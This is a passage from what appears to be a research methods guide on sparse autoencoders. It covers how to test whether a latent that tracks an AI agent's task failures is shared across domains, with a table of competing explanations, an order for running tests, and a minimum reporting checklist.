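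The researcher should then zero the whole web latent. If rechecks fall from 64 to, say, 35 percent, the agent uses the part of that latent that is specific to web forms and doesn't seem to use the shared part. A probe could still read something the two domains share, but the latent would not be domain-general, because the agent would have to use it the same way in both domains. If zeroing the whole latent has no effect either, the experiment can't show whether the agent uses the shared part, because the model may already have copied the information to a later token.

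### What each explanation predicts

The table assumes that the researcher found the candidate in Python. Rows that share a letter are pairs that no single test separates.

| Explanation | Candidate's recall | Python-trained probe on web forms | Web failures that the candidate misses | Without error words | In wider dictionaries | Removing the Python-derived direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
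| Shared concept in one latent (B) | High in every domain | Works | Few | Fires | May split or develop gaps | Affects both domains |
| Split concept (A, C) | High in one domain | Works, unless the shared part is weak | Another latent supplies the direction | Fires | More narrow latents with related directions | Affects both, unless the shared part is weak |
| Absorbed concept (A) | High, with gaps | Works | Another latent supplies the direction | Fires | Larger gaps | Affects both domains |
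| Merged concepts | High in several domains | At chance | Few | Fires | Separate latents with unrelated directions | Affects Python only |
| Surface cue (B) | High where the cue occurs | Works where the cue occurs | The cue is missing | Silent | Usually recurs | May affect both domains |
| Domain-specific concept (C) | High in one domain | At chance | No latent supplies the direction | Fires | Recurs or splits within Python | Affects Python only |

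Pair A is a split concept and an absorbed concept. The two differ in degree, and the standard tests can put the same latent in either class. The candidate's F1 pooled over all four domains is 0.50, and adding the web latent raises it to 0.63. This increase of 0.13 is far above the usual threshold of 0.03, so the k-sparse test would count the web latent as part of a split. The absorption rate on web forms would then be zero, because it includes only cases where all the main latents are inactive. The audit's 65 percent absorption rate depends on treating the candidate as the only main latent.

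*Tree SAE* also requires a latent to have an F1 above 0.4 before it counts as representing a concept. The candidate passes on the pooled data but scores only 0.21 on web forms. The web latent scores 0.23 on the pooled data and 0.67 on web forms. The mix of domains in the test set therefore determines which latent counts as representing failure under this rule.

Pair B consists of a shared concept and a surface cue that occurs in every domain. According to the table, the results for the two should differ when the researcher removes error words. But a latent that keeps firing may be responding to a cue the researcher missed, and one that stops may have stopped because the edit hid the failure. The researcher should also test the edit itself, for example by checking whether the agent still behaves as if the task had failed.

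Pair C matters most for the claim and is the hardest to resolve, because a probe trained on one domain can score close to chance even when a weak shared direction exists. Training on more domains, the remedy given earlier, helps tell the two members of the pair apart.

Several rows describe the same model with different dictionaries. The model has a shared concept whether one latent represents it, several latents split it, or a more specific latent absorbs part of it. Merged concepts are domain-specific concepts that the dictionary fails to separate. A researcher who only wants to know whether the model's concept is general can therefore leave pair A unresolved.

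### The order of tests when time is short

The cheapest tests come first, except where a later result could change the meaning of an earlier one.

1. Fix the meaning of failure, match failures with successes, and train a classifier on the text alone to see how far wording could explain any transfer.
2. Train the probes and test them across domains. This can start with little data. For GPT-2, Cho and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.69 with 25 labelled answers and 0.76 with 100, using only the distance to the average activation of each class.
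3. Measure the candidate's recall and false alarms in each domain.
4. For failures that the probe catches and the candidate misses, find the latents that supply the probe direction.
5. Add and remove error words, then rerun the probe, the candidate and any absorbing latent.
6. Ablate the shared direction on a few dozen runs per domain, with a random direction as a control.
7. Repeat the search in public dictionaries of other widths and L0 values, and train new seeds last.

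Steps 2 to 4 can use activations saved from a single pass over the 8,000 runs. Someone with only a day could do the first five steps, with perhaps 50 edited runs per domain, and learn whether the candidate deserves more work. The results would support only the claim that the domains seem to share a readable direction, since they would not show whether the model uses it.

If the probes fail on every new domain in step 2, the researcher can skip the search for absorbing latents and look for a better layer, token or set of training domains. If step 5 shows that a cue explains the firings, training more dictionaries is unlikely to help, because the cue will probably recur in them.

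### A minimum report

A reader needs at least the following to judge a claim that a success or failure latent is general:

- Widths: the width of every dictionary searched, including those where the search failed, and the type of SAE. Training choices can change the absorption rate directly. Jin and colleagues found that absorption fell steadily as they strengthened their consistency penalty, while reconstruction suffered only at the highest setting.
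- L0: the value for each dictionary. Chanin and colleagues got the cleanest first-letter latents in Gemma 2 2B at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the earlier layers and 50 to 100 in the later ones. This is well below the value of about 200 that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso favour for the same model, so a reader can't assume that everyone would choose the same setting.
- Seeds: how many runs the researcher searched, how many contained a match, and the matching rule. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports both the share of latents with any counterpart above a cosine of 0.7 and the stricter count that Paulo and Belrose used. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends also reporting how many matched pairs have similar effects on the model's output.
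- Recall by domain: the numbers of cases and false alarms behind each figure, with the layer and tokens used. For absorption rates, the report should also name the main latents and the probe's training domains. To compare two dictionaries, the researcher can rerun the test five times with different seeds and adopt the rule that Chanin uses for other benchmarks, under which two single scores must differ by 3.93 standard deviations. If the reruns vary by two points, absorption rates of 65 and 60 percent are indistinguishable.
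- Base rates: the failure rate in the test set and wherever someone plans to use the latent. On the web forms in the audit, half the runs are failures, so flagging everything has an F1 of 0.67, compared with 0.76 for the two latents. If only 5 percent of forms failed in use, the pair's precision would drop from 94 to 47 percent.
- Controls: the scores of the text classifier, shuffled labels and a frozen SAE, and the effects of random interventions. In a steering test on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, Cho and colleagues moved the error rate by 9.1 percentage points with the correctness direction and by less than one point with a random direction. If the researcher skipped a control or used a single run, the report should say so, as Nagilla and colleagues do when they call their results descriptive because they have no repeated seeds or error bars.
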